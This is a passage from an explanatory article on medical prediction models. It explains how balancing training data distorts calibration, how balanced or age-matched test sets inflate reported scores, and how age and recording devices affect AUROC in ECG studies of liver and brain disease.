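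The researchers put 2,695 women at random into the training data and 674 into the test data. They predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of papillary structures, which are small growths on the tumour's inner wall. Undersampling discarded 1,659 of the 2,177 benign tumours in the training data, while oversampling and SMOTE added about as many malignant ones. The test data kept their original proportions. These are the results for ordinary logistic regression:

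| | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity at a cut-off of 50% | 31% | 71% | 70% | 69% |
| Specificity at a cut-off of 50% | 96% | 74% | 77% | 78% |
| Calibration intercept | 0.06 | −1.50 | −1.37 | −1.32 |
| Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The calibration intercept is the amount that must be added to the logarithm of the predicted odds to make the predictions right on average. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. The training data contain 2,177 benign and 518 malignant tumours, so balancing multiplies the odds by 4.2. By the odds-shift rule, this should lower the intercept by the logarithm of 4.2, which is 1.44. The observed intercepts are all close to −1.44.

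The calibration slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated, which is a common result of overfitting. The slope was lowest after undersampling, which left the fewest women in the training data.

At a 50% cut-off, balancing raises the number of malignant tumours found from about 43 to about 99 of 140. Lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gives the same increase without balancing. The unbalanced model then has a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76%, much the same as the three balanced models.

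To measure what the shift would mean for treatment, van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit, which rewards each correct referral and subtracts a penalty for each unnecessary one:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of patients

Here *t* is the risk at which doctors would refer a woman. A *t* of 10% means they accept up to nine unnecessary referrals for each correct one, so each false positive counts 1/9 as much as a true positive. At a *t* of 50% the two count equally. At this threshold, the unbalanced model has about 43 true and 21 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.03. The undersampled model has about 99 true and 139 false positives, for a net benefit of −0.06. Referring nobody has a net benefit of 0, so the clinic would do better to refer nobody than to use the undersampled model.

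The balanced models had a negative net benefit at every cut-off from 30% upwards. A clinic using one of these models to refer women with a risk above 30% would refer nearly everyone with a true risk above 9%.

### Why undersampling can lower AUROC

Undersampling left enough women to train a model that ranked patients well, because the model had only three predictors and the data included 518 malignant tumours. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors and a prevalence of 30%, 10% or 1%. They generated 2,000 training datasets for each of the 24 combinations and tested every model on 100,000 new patients. Balancing did not raise the median AUROC in any combination.

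Oversampling and SMOTE lowered it by at most about 0.01. Undersampling did more damage when cases were rare and predictors were many, as these results for 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1% show:

| Predictors | No balancing | Undersampling, ordinary logistic regression | Undersampling, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
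| 24 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Undersampling these data keeps about 25 cases and 25 non-cases and discards about 2,450 patients. With 24 predictors, the ordinary model could separate the remaining cases and non-cases perfectly in 62% of the datasets. The true AUROC was only about 0.75, so this perfect separation came from fitting chance patterns. Even when non-cases are plentiful, they show which measurements are normal, and training on more of them makes the estimate of each predictor's weight more precise. Piccininni and colleagues likewise warn that balancing can waste data and produce less valid models.

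The calibration intercepts again matched the rule. At a prevalence of 1%, the logarithm of the odds shift is 4.6, and the median intercepts after balancing were −4.5 or lower. At 10%, the logarithm is 2.2, and the median intercepts were −2.1 or lower.

### Machine-learning models

Logistic regression estimates probabilities directly, and balancing might still help the more flexible methods that developers now often prefer. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, tested six algorithms in 18 simulated settings, with 2,000 datasets for each. The best achievable AUROC was about 0.85. At a prevalence of 20% or 2%, balanced models overstated risk with every algorithm, except that random forests trained on oversampled data stayed well calibrated at 20%.

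The effect on AUROC depended on the algorithm. The table shows median AUROCs at a prevalence of 2%, with eight predictors and 1,797 training records, about 36 of them cases.

| Algorithm | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
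| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Undersampling raised the support vector machine's AUROC by 0.13, a real improvement in ranking and the best evidence for balancing in any of these studies. But the result only matched logistic regression without balancing, so a developer could have reached the same AUROC with the simpler model. Two algorithms with built-in undersampling, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.81 without further balancing. They did better in the settings with 16 predictors, but often with worse calibration.

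Oversampling also made some predictions far too extreme. The calibration slope fell from 0.84 to 0.25 for XGBoost and from 1.41 to 0.14 for the support vector machine. Tuning may be part of the reason. Carriero and colleagues balanced the training data before using it to choose settings by cross-validation, so copies of one case could be on both sides of a tuning split. The final test was still fair, but such tuning favours settings that let a model memorise the copies. Logistic regression, which needed no tuning, had a much smaller drop, from 0.90 to 0.72.

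Carriero and colleagues repeated the comparison with 34,098 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, 17% of whom died within 90 days of admission. They trained the models on 976 patients and tested them on the rest. Every model trained on balanced data overstated the risk of death, this time including the random forest with oversampling. Balancing lowered the AUROC for every algorithm except the support vector machine, whose AUROC rose slightly. A random forest trained on unbalanced data had the highest AUROC.

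### Ten clinical datasets

In *Tipping the balance*, Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effects in published clinical models. They invited the original developers of several models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data. The ten datasets covered 605,842 patients and included diabetes, heart disease, sepsis and deaths in intensive care. Outcome rates ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. They compared each balanced model with its unbalanced counterpart on held-out data and took the median difference.

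| Method | Median change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Oversampling | −0.002 |
| Undersampling | −0.004 (not statistically significant) |
| SMOTE | −0.01 |

The Brier score worsened by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. This is a large change for rare outcomes. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, XGBoost had a Brier score of 0.027 without balancing and 0.184 after undersampling. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored about 0.038. Both models had an AUROC of 0.83.

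Some individual changes in AUROC were larger than the medians. In a dataset of 5,636 people with prediabetes, about 3% of whom died from heart disease, the AUROC of logistic regression for predicting these deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.65 with undersampling and to 0.62 with SMOTE. But undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91. That dataset has 3.7 million measurements, so many remained even after undersampling, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

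The published calibration intercepts can also be used to check the odds-shift rule on real patients. The fourth column below shows the intercept the rule predicts for an otherwise perfectly calibrated model.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Model | Predicted by the rule | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | Logistic regression | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
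| Raised ketones | 21.6% | Logistic regression | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | Neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | Logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death within 48 hours | 4.6% | Gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

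The rule is accurate to within 0.1 for logistic regression with all three methods, and with undersampling it works for every model in the table. It can fail when developers add records and then train a flexible model. Gradient boosting can probably fit identical copies of a record by raising the predicted risk in a tiny region around them, which leaves most other predictions nearly unchanged. This could also be why oversampling sometimes did little harm to the calibration of random forests in simulations by Carriero and colleagues, who did not explain the result.

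### Recalibration

Developers who have already balanced the training data can shift the predictions back. The simplest way is to multiply the predicted odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, a predicted risk of 68% then becomes 10% again. Piccininni and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind and found that it generally improved calibration and left the AUROC unchanged.

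The correction requires the true prevalence and a model whose intercept shifts by the expected amount, which is 3 here. In the table above, the intercept for gradient boosting with oversampling moved by less than 1, so dividing its predicted odds by the full factor of about 21 would make them roughly eight times too low.

Estimating the shift from data with the original proportions is safer. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted only the intercept on the unbalanced training data, and the median calibration intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03. Refitting the intercept can't correct the slope. Carriero and colleagues made the same kind of correction using the test patients' own outcomes, which favors the correction because it guarantees the right average prediction, but the balanced models were still rarely better calibrated than the unbalanced ones. The exceptions were random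 forests with undersampling or oversampling, and support vector machines with undersampling.

Platt scaling also adjusts the slope, by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's predictions. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that the method is popular but was not designed for this purpose. They conclude that it may be suitable after undersampling if it could also have calibrated the same kind of model trained on all the data, but that developers should not assume this.

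Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues report the most favourable results for recalibration in *Impact of random oversampling and random undersampling*. They predicted 21 outcomes in people with treated depression, using up to 100,000 patients from each of three American insurance databases and one German database of medical records. Cases were rare, with a median of 84 non-cases per case. The researchers balanced the data to 20, 10, 2 and 1 non-cases per case, and the predicted risks became more exaggerated as the ratio approached 1. After recalibration to the original ratio, the calibration curves looked like those of the unbalanced models, except that random forests with oversampling slightly understated the risk. Recalibration would have this effect if the duplicated cases had raised the forests' predictions by less than the correction assumes.

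Unlike Carriero and colleagues, the researchers balanced only the training folds when they tuned the models, and they had far more patients. Both differences may have helped recalibration work. But the AUROC did not improve on average, either in the same database or in the other three, so the recalibrated models were at best about as good as the models trained without balancing. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out, balancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if balancing improves how well the model ranks patients by risk.

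### The case for balancing

Most developers who balance their data want to avoid missing sick patients. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Fetal Health Classification* (2026), a study of heart-rate recordings from unborn babies, argues that a model trained on mostly healthy patients favours the larger class and may fail to recognise rare diseases. *Machine Learning Readmission Risk Modeling* (2019) predicted which children would return to hospital, using data in which 3.7% did. Its model detected a much smaller share of readmissions when the developers left out SMOTE.

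The danger of missing patients is real, but the fall in sensitivity depends on the cut-off. When only 3.7% of children return, a well-calibrated model will rarely give any child a risk above 50%, so a cut-off of 50% misses almost all of them. Lowering the cut-off solves this without retraining. The readmission study also argues that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed readmission, which is a good reason for a low cut-off. Balancing the training data also lowers the effective cut-off, but the prevalence determines how far. At 3.7%, training at 1:1 with a cut-off of 50% amounts to accepting up to 26 false alarms for each correct one. If the hospital will accept at most nine, it can set the cut-off of a calibrated model to 10%.

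Some algorithms rank patients badly when cases are rare, and moving the cut-off cannot fix a bad ranking. Balancing is easier to justify for these algorithms, since it improved support vector machines and random forests at a prevalence of 2%. Developers can first try a different algorithm, because unbalanced logistic regression did as well as the best balanced model in that setting. If they have a reason to keep the original algorithm, they can balance the training data, check the AUROC on test data they have not balanced, and recalibrate the model.

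Undersampling also reduces the computing time needed for training. Using it to balance all 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements in the intensive-care dataset would leave about 135,000, less than 4% of them. With that many records the loss of information matters little, and the odds-shift rule is reliable for undersampling, so a developer can save the computing time and then correct the predictions. In a dataset of 2,695 women, the time saved is too little to justify balancing. Oversampling and SMOTE do not save time, because they make the training data larger.

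Finally, calibration doesn't matter if a hospital uses only the order of the scores, for example to phone the 50 patients at highest risk each week. Inflated scores do no harm there, but balancing helps only if it improves the ranking, and on average it did not in the ten clinical datasets or the four large databases. The inflation would matter again if a doctor later read a score of 0.68 as a 68% risk.

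### A case study that favours balancing

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) defend balancing for tasks of this kind in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days among 7,570 urology patients, 10% of whom were readmitted. They accept that balanced models overstate risk, but argue that they can still be useful when doctors mainly need to tell high-risk from low-risk patients. Balancing raised the AUROC of their random forest from 0.82 to as much as 0.96.

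| Training data (share of cases) | Random forest, AUROC | Logistic regression, AUROC | Logistic regression, sensitivity | Logistic regression, positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10%) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 9% | 53% |
| Undersampling (50%) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 66% | 70% |
| SMOTE (20%) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 20% | 58% |
| SMOTE (30%) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 36% | 65% |
| SMOTE (40%) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 54% | 69% |
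| SMOTE (50%) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 72% | 71% |
| ADASYN (50%) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 77% | 74% |

In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with eight predictors and 2% prevalence, balancing raised the AUROC of a random forest by at most 0.04. The test data may explain the much larger gain here. Welvaars and colleagues set aside 30% of the patients and balanced only the rest to prevent leakage, but they calculated the scores for the balanced models by five-fold cross-validation on each dataset. If the folds came from data that were already balanced, the test records included synthetic patients, as in the preterm studies.

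The scores for logistic regression support this reading. Its AUROC is 0.77 in every row except the last. If the model's ranking of patients and the test patients themselves stay the same, flagging more people raises sensitivity but normally lowers positive predictive value. In the SMOTE rows, both rise together, which would happen if the test data contained a larger share of cases each time.

In the undersampling row, sensitivity is 66% and positive predictive value is 70%. In a test set that is half cases, these figures imply a specificity of about 72%, which is plausible for an AUROC of 0.77. Among real patients, of whom 10% return, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 21%.

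Undersampling, which cannot leak in this way, raised the random forest's AUROC by only 0.01. Large gains appeared only where SMOTE or ADASYN had added records, and mostly for flexible models. The study is therefore weak evidence that balancing improves ranking, but its argument about tasks that need only a ranking does not depend on these figures.

### What a study has to report

Three of the four models predict a risk of about 32% for a woman whose actual risk of ovarian cancer is 10%. Neither AUROC nor sensitivity reveals this error. The four models have similar AUROCs, and the balanced models have higher sensitivity at a 50% risk threshold.

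Many studies do not report calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks. The readmission study used positive predictive value, the F1 score and AUROC, on the grounds that accuracy is misleading for rare outcomes, but none of these measures directly compares predicted risks with observed ones. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 71 empirical studies in their history of SMOTE and found no calibration measure in any of them.

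A calibration plot or intercept would reveal the problem, as long as the test data have the same prevalence as the patients the model is meant for. If the developers also balanced the test data, a model that overstates everyone's risk can look well calibrated.

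## Balanced and age-matched test sets: ECG models of liver and brain disease

Balancing the test data distorts calibration and also raises some published scores without any change in the model. If researchers also choose the healthy patients by hand, the AUROC can rise too. Two recent studies diagnosed liver and brain disease from ECGs and left their test data unbalanced. Their results raise the related question of how much of an AUROC comes from the patients' ages.

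### Predictive value and prevalence

Suppose researchers test a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. The table shows the results when half of the patients have the disease and when 2% do.

| | 500 cases, 500 non-cases | 20 cases, 980 non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model flags | 400 | 16 |
| Non-cases the model flags | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/450 = 89% | 16/114 = 14% |

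The model is equally good in both columns. At 2% prevalence there are 49 non-cases for every case, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than correct ones. A paper that reports 89% from a balanced test set is therefore not telling doctors what a positive result would mean in their clinic. Readers can work that out from the sensitivity, the specificity and the clinic's prevalence *p*:

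positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

This conversion assumes that sensitivity and specificity would be the same in the clinic. That is reasonable if the researchers balanced the test set by dropping non-cases at random, but not if they selected the non-cases in some other way.

### Dropping non-cases at random

Dropping non-cases at random leaves the AUROC unchanged on average but raises the area under the precision-recall curve. The earlier example had two cases with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and non-cases with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose ten non-cases have each of those three scores, and a random draw keeps one at each score.

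| | 30 non-cases | 3 non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precision when the model finds the first case | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Precision when the model finds both cases | 2/12 | 2/3 |
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Average precision is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. For a model that scores patients at random, this area roughly equals the prevalence, so balancing a test set in which 2% of patients are cases raises it from about 0.02 to 0.50.

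Differences in prevalence can reverse a comparison between groups. In *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. The condition affected 23.0% of the men in the test data and 12.4% of the women. The model separated people with and without the condition better among women, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.87, but its area under the precision-recall curve was higher among men, at 0.73 against 0.63. Men and women differ in other ways too, but the higher prevalence in men is the most likely reason for their higher precision-recall area.

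### Hand-picked controls

Researchers often compare patients who have a disease with controls, people selected from those without it. The AUROC then depends on who the controls are. Suppose a model, on average, scores a patient with the disease above 95% of healthy volunteers but above only 60% of people with a similar disease. The AUROC is 0.95 with volunteers as controls, but 0.78 in a clinic where half the people without the disease have the similar one and the other half are healthy. Strodthoff and colleagues point out that control groups in other ECG studies include few of the relevant diseases, which makes those studies hard to compare with their own test on emergency patients.

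Choosing unusually sick cases has the same effect. The Mayo Clinic developed a neural network that detects cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, from an ECG. According to the *Proceedings of the 2024 Transplant AI Symposium*, the data came from 5,212 people who later had a liver transplant and 20,728 controls of similar age and sex. When the researchers also matched the controls one-to-one on other illnesses, the AUROC was 0.893. In Mayo Clinic's *Convolutional neural network detects and estimates severity of cirrhosis using ECG findings*, the developers acknowledge that these patients were sick enough to need a transplant and say they are building another model for earlier stages. A later network, trained on 12,930 patients whose cirrhosis had shown up in scans or diagnostic codes, had an AUROC of 0.858. A drop is expected with less severe cases, but the two networks also had different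 training data and controls, so severity may not explain all of it.

The transplant model had a sensitivity of 84.9% and a specificity of 83.2%. About a fifth of its patients were cases, which gives a positive predictive value of 56%. If only 1% of patients had cirrhosis, that value would be about 5%, even if the model detected mild cirrhosis as reliably as severe cirrhosis.

A randomised trial has since tested an ECG model for liver disease in primary care. EMJ's *AI ECG Screening Improves Liver Cirrhosis Detection* reports that the trial included 15,596 adults under 98 care teams, half of which saw the model's results. Among patients the model flagged, 4.4% were newly diagnosed with advanced liver disease within 180 days if their team saw the result, compared with 1.1% if it did not. The model therefore helped doctors find the disease, although most flagged patients were not diagnosed with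 it. The 4.4% is not a positive predictive value, because some flagged patients may have had liver disease that nobody looked for. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Enhanced ECGs Doubles Detection of Advanced chronic Liver Disease* notes that clinicians varied in how closely they followed the alerts.

### An AUROC of 0.73 from age alone

Age can raise the AUROC even if nobody has selected the controls. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 older patients, 20% of whom have a disease, and 1,000 younger patients, 2% of whom have it. A model uses no measurements and scores every older patient 1 and every younger patient 0.

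| | Cases | Non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients, score 1 | 200 | 800 |
| Younger patients, score 0 | 20 | 980 |

There are 220 × 1,780 = 391,600 pairs of a case and a non-case. In 196,000 of them the case is older and ranks higher, in 16,000 the case is younger and ranks lower, and the other 179,600 are tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (196,000 + 89,800)/391,600, or 0.73. Within each age band all the scores are equal, so the AUROC there is 0.5.

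As in PTB-XL, matching the folds on age and diagnosis preserves this advantage. Each of the ten matched folds has 100 older patients, 20 of them cases, and 100 younger patients, two of them cases, so the AUROC is 0.73 in every fold.

Age-matched controls remove the difference in age bands between cases and non-cases. If the researchers choose one non-case from the same age band for each case, each group in the test set has 200 older and 20 younger patients, and the AUROC from age band alone falls to 0.5. Any AUROC above 0.5 would have to come from something other than the age band.

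However, the matched controls no longer resemble the hospital's non-cases. If doctors treated every older patient as positive, the specificity would be 55% among all the non-cases (980/1,780) but only 9% among the matched controls (20/220). Calculating predictive value from the 9% figure would give the wrong result for the hospital.

### Liver disease

In *Electrocardiogram-based diagnosis of liver diseases*, Lopez Alcaraz, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2024) trained a separate XGBoost model for each of six overlapping diagnoses. The models used eight standard ECG measurements, such as the time between heartbeats, and the patient's age and sex. The team took data on emergency and intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a Boston archive, and split it into folds matched on diagnosis, age and sex. They did not balance the training data because Carriero and colleagues had found that balancing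 harmed calibration. They also tested the models on ECGs from a hospital in South Korea.

To find out what age and sex contributed, they also trained some models on those two traits alone and others on the ECG measurements alone. Each cell gives the AUROC in Boston, then in South Korea.

| Diagnosis | All features | Age and sex only | ECG only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic liver disease | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
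| Alcoholic cirrhosis | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis without ascites | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.78 |
| Hepatic failure | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Hepatic failure, unspecified | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| Hepatic failure without coma | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.81 |

For alcoholic liver disease, a model given only age and sex has an AUROC within 0.07 of the full model's in Boston and within 0.05 in South Korea. A reader who saw only the AUROC of 0.80 could easily attribute most of it to the ECG. For hepatic failure, the ECG measurements matter more than age and sex at both hospitals. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues write that combining the ECG with age and sex always helped, but for hepatic failure without coma, the ECG-only model had a higher AUROC than the combined model in South Korea, where only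 73 patients had that diagnosis.

Low prevalence also limits the models' practical use. At the cut-off the team used, the model for alcoholic liver disease had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 74% in Boston. Its positive predictive value would be 73% in a balanced test set, but it is about 6% at the real prevalence of 2.2%.

### The oldest patients

The study also calculated the AUROC separately for women, men and each quarter of the age range. The oldest quarter was 78 or over in Boston and 65 or over in South Korea.

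| Diagnosis and hospital | Women | Men | Youngest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Oldest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic liver disease, Boston | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Alcoholic liver disease, South Korea | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Hepatic failure, Boston | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Hepatic failure, South Korea | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

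Among the oldest patients in Boston, the AUROC was below 0.5 for five of the six diagnoses. Taken literally, these values mean that the models tended to give old patients with liver disease lower scores than old patients without it. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues mention a decline in this group but conclude that the models work across demographic groups.

The study does not give the number of cases in each age group, which matters here. The Boston archive has 2,428 patients with alcoholic liver disease, so a test fold with a twentieth of the data has about 120. If a quarter of them were 78 or over, that would be 30 patients, but there were probably far fewer, because the model links the disease to middle age and lowers the predicted risk for older patients.

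When non-cases are plentiful, the AUROC of a useless model has a standard error of about 1/√(12*n*), where *n* is the number of cases. The standard error is 0.05 with 30 patients and 0.13 with five, so an AUROC of 0.36 would be surprising with 30 patients but not with five. The five low values are also not independent, because everyone with alcoholic cirrhosis also counts as having alcoholic liver disease. In South Korea the models ranked the oldest patients about as well as the others, so the ECG signs of liver disease probably do not reverse in old age. The Boston figures do not show whether the models work in old patients.

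The published confidence intervals are unreliable. For alcoholic liver disease in Boston, the study gives a 95% interval of 0.8020 to 0.8035, but a standard formula gives roughly 0.75 to 0.85 with about 120 patients. For cirrhosis without ascites, the AUROC of 0.7819 lies outside its own interval, which ends at 0.7817. The team used such intervals to conclude that the combined models were significantly better than the others, so that conclusion needs a new calculation that resamples whole patients.

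*Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) includes the counts that readers need. For people under 50, it lists 142 ECGs with structural heart disease and 280 without, alongside an AUROC of 0.683 (interval 0.628 to 0.736).

### Brain disease

In *Explainable and externally validated machine learning for neuropsychiatric diagnosis via electrocardiograms*, Lopez Alcaraz, Oloyede and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to brain disease, using the same ten features, the same hospitals and folds built in the same way.

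| Diagnosis | AUROC, Boston | AUROC, South Korea | Prevalence, Boston | Prevalence, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.04% | 0.13% |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.94% | 0.21% |
| Brain damage from lack of oxygen | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| Vascular dementia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.57% | 0.11% |
| Unspecified dementia | 0.85 | 0.86 | 2.60% | 0.12% |
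| Delirium | 0.71 | 0.78 | 3.41% | 0.12% |

The team examined many diagnoses and reported these six because each had an AUROC above 0.7 at both hospitals. Some may have passed that mark partly by luck, so the figures are probably a little too high.

The AUROC was higher in South Korea than in Boston for all six diagnoses, but for at least some of them this may reflect the patients' ages rather than unusually strong external validation. Age was the most important predictor of every diagnosis, and being older raised the predicted risk of all except brain damage. The Korean patients were also much younger, with a median age of 52 against 66 in Boston. A 78-year-old with Alzheimer's disease is older than about three quarters of the Boston patients, but would be older than well over three quarters of the Korean patients, whose oldest quarter begins at 65. A model that ranked people by age alone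 could therefore have a higher AUROC in South Korea. The study has no model based only on age and sex and no results by age group, so readers cannot tell how much the ECG added.

Drugs are another possible source of the signal. Some medicines for Alzheimer's disease slow the heart, and antipsychotics can change its rhythm. The team acknowledges that a model might detect the treatment, because the diagnostic codes cover people already being treated as well as new patients. Detecting treatment would not help doctors find undiagnosed people.

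### Whether age should count

Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues chose not to use matched controls in the liver study. They compared patients with each diagnosis to everyone else in the archive, which they call the most realistic control group conceivable. For a screening tool, they are right. A hospital sees both old and young patients and knows their ages, and a model that ignored age would predict less well. Removing the age difference from the test set would also violate the principle of targeted validation, because the test patients would no longer resemble the patients the model will be used on.

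However, the same paper also claims that liver disease leaves a "distinctive fingerprint" in the ECG. An AUROC that includes the effect of age cannot support this claim, because age would raise the AUROC even if the ECG contained no information about the liver. The gain in AUROC over age and sex alone is better evidence, and it was 0.07 for alcoholic liver disease and 0.09 for hepatic failure in Boston.

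Age and sex cost nothing to collect, so a hospital deciding whether to buy an ECG screening model should also ask how much it improves on predictions from age and sex alone. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines*, Ellis and Patel compared models based on age, sex and education with models that also used blood protein measurements. They did this for all 607 disease outcomes defined in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. For most outcomes, the mean AUROC differed by between 0% and 10%, and they judged the simpler models competitive given how much the results varied between folds. For heart disease and stroke, the added measurements improved on traditional risk calculators by less than 5%. A model that uses a new kind of biological measurement may therefore owe much of a high AUROC to age, sex and education.

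Even without age as a feature, an "ECG-only" model can still pick up some of the effect of age, because some ECG measurements change as people get older. ECGs also differ between the sexes. *TIBECG* (2026) treats these demographic differences as a privacy problem and proposes a way to protect demographic information when researchers release ECG recordings.

### Comparing patients of the same age

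The statisticians Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe developed a measure that separates the effect of age from the rest of the signal without discarding any patients. Their covariate-adjusted AUROC is the probability that a case scores higher than a non-case of the same age. Researchers who group patients into age bands can calculate the AUROC within each band and average the results, weighting each band by its share of the cases. For the model that used only the age band, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.73.

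The results of Zhou and colleagues contain enough detail to do the calculation for a real ECG model.

| Age | Patients | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 59 | 2,124 | 289 | 0.874 |
| 60 to 69 | 1,318 | 219 | 0.872 |
| 70 to 79 | 1,154 | 250 | 0.897 |
| 80 and over | 846 | 204 | 0.873 |

The weighted average is 0.879 and the ordinary AUROC is 0.884, so differences between these age bands add only about 0.005, although the condition is almost twice as common in the oldest band as in the youngest. Patients within each band still differ in age, especially in the first, so narrower bands might lower the weighted average slightly. The same calculation is impossible for the liver study without the number of cases in each age group.

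Matching answers a similar question by discarding patients. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) used it to study why models that read eye photographs and chest X-rays get worse when information about age and sex is removed from their features. The models may be using a shortcut, such as treating old-looking eyes as diseased. Or disease and ageing may change the image in similar ways, so that removing the information about age also removes some of the information about disease. Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, and where possible of the same sex, then removed the information again. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis among these pairs, so the removal should still make the models worse if the overlap is real, but not if they were only using a shortcut.

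In PAPILA, a set of eye photographs in which the healthy people are younger than those with glaucoma, removing age and sex information lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09. Among 79 age-matched pairs, Sharma could no longer detect any loss. The models still had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on these pairs, so they had learned signs of glaucoma as well as the demographic shortcut. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a small loss remained after matching on age and disappeared only after matching on sex too. Researchers who match on age alone can therefore mistake an effect of sex for an effect of the disease.

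Further training on PAPILA left one model's AUROC unchanged but nearly doubled the strength of the association between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes. The model would now flag more healthy old people, a change not reflected in the AUROC.

### Recording devices

A model can exploit the recording device in much the same way as it exploits age. If a hospital records its sickest patients on one machine, traces of that machine in the ECG will predict disease. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, devised a test that reverses the link between device and diagnosis without changing any ECG. Suppose the test data contain these 100 patients:

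| | Cases | Non-cases | Cases after reweighting | Non-cases after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Device B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The test gives each case from device A a weight of 1/4 and each non-case from device A a weight of 4, and reverses these weights for device B. The AUROC of a model that recognises only the device falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Because the AUROC might also change for other reasons, the researchers train a second classifier on data weighted so that device and diagnosis are unrelated, and measure how much more the first classifier's AUROC falls than the second's.

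They applied this to large pretrained ECG networks, using the devices recorded in PTB-XL. ECGFounder relied on the device, and removing one component of its features eliminated 91% of the excess fall. They found no reliance for a pair of devices that had almost no link with the diagnosis. CLEF-Small also relied on the device, but the same remedy would have lowered its ordinary AUROC by 0.039 because the component also carried information about the disease. In PTB-XL, the device also reflects when the ECG was made and the kind of patient the hospital was treating, so removing all information about the device can also remove information about the diagnosis.

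## Recommended practice for splitting, balancing and reporting

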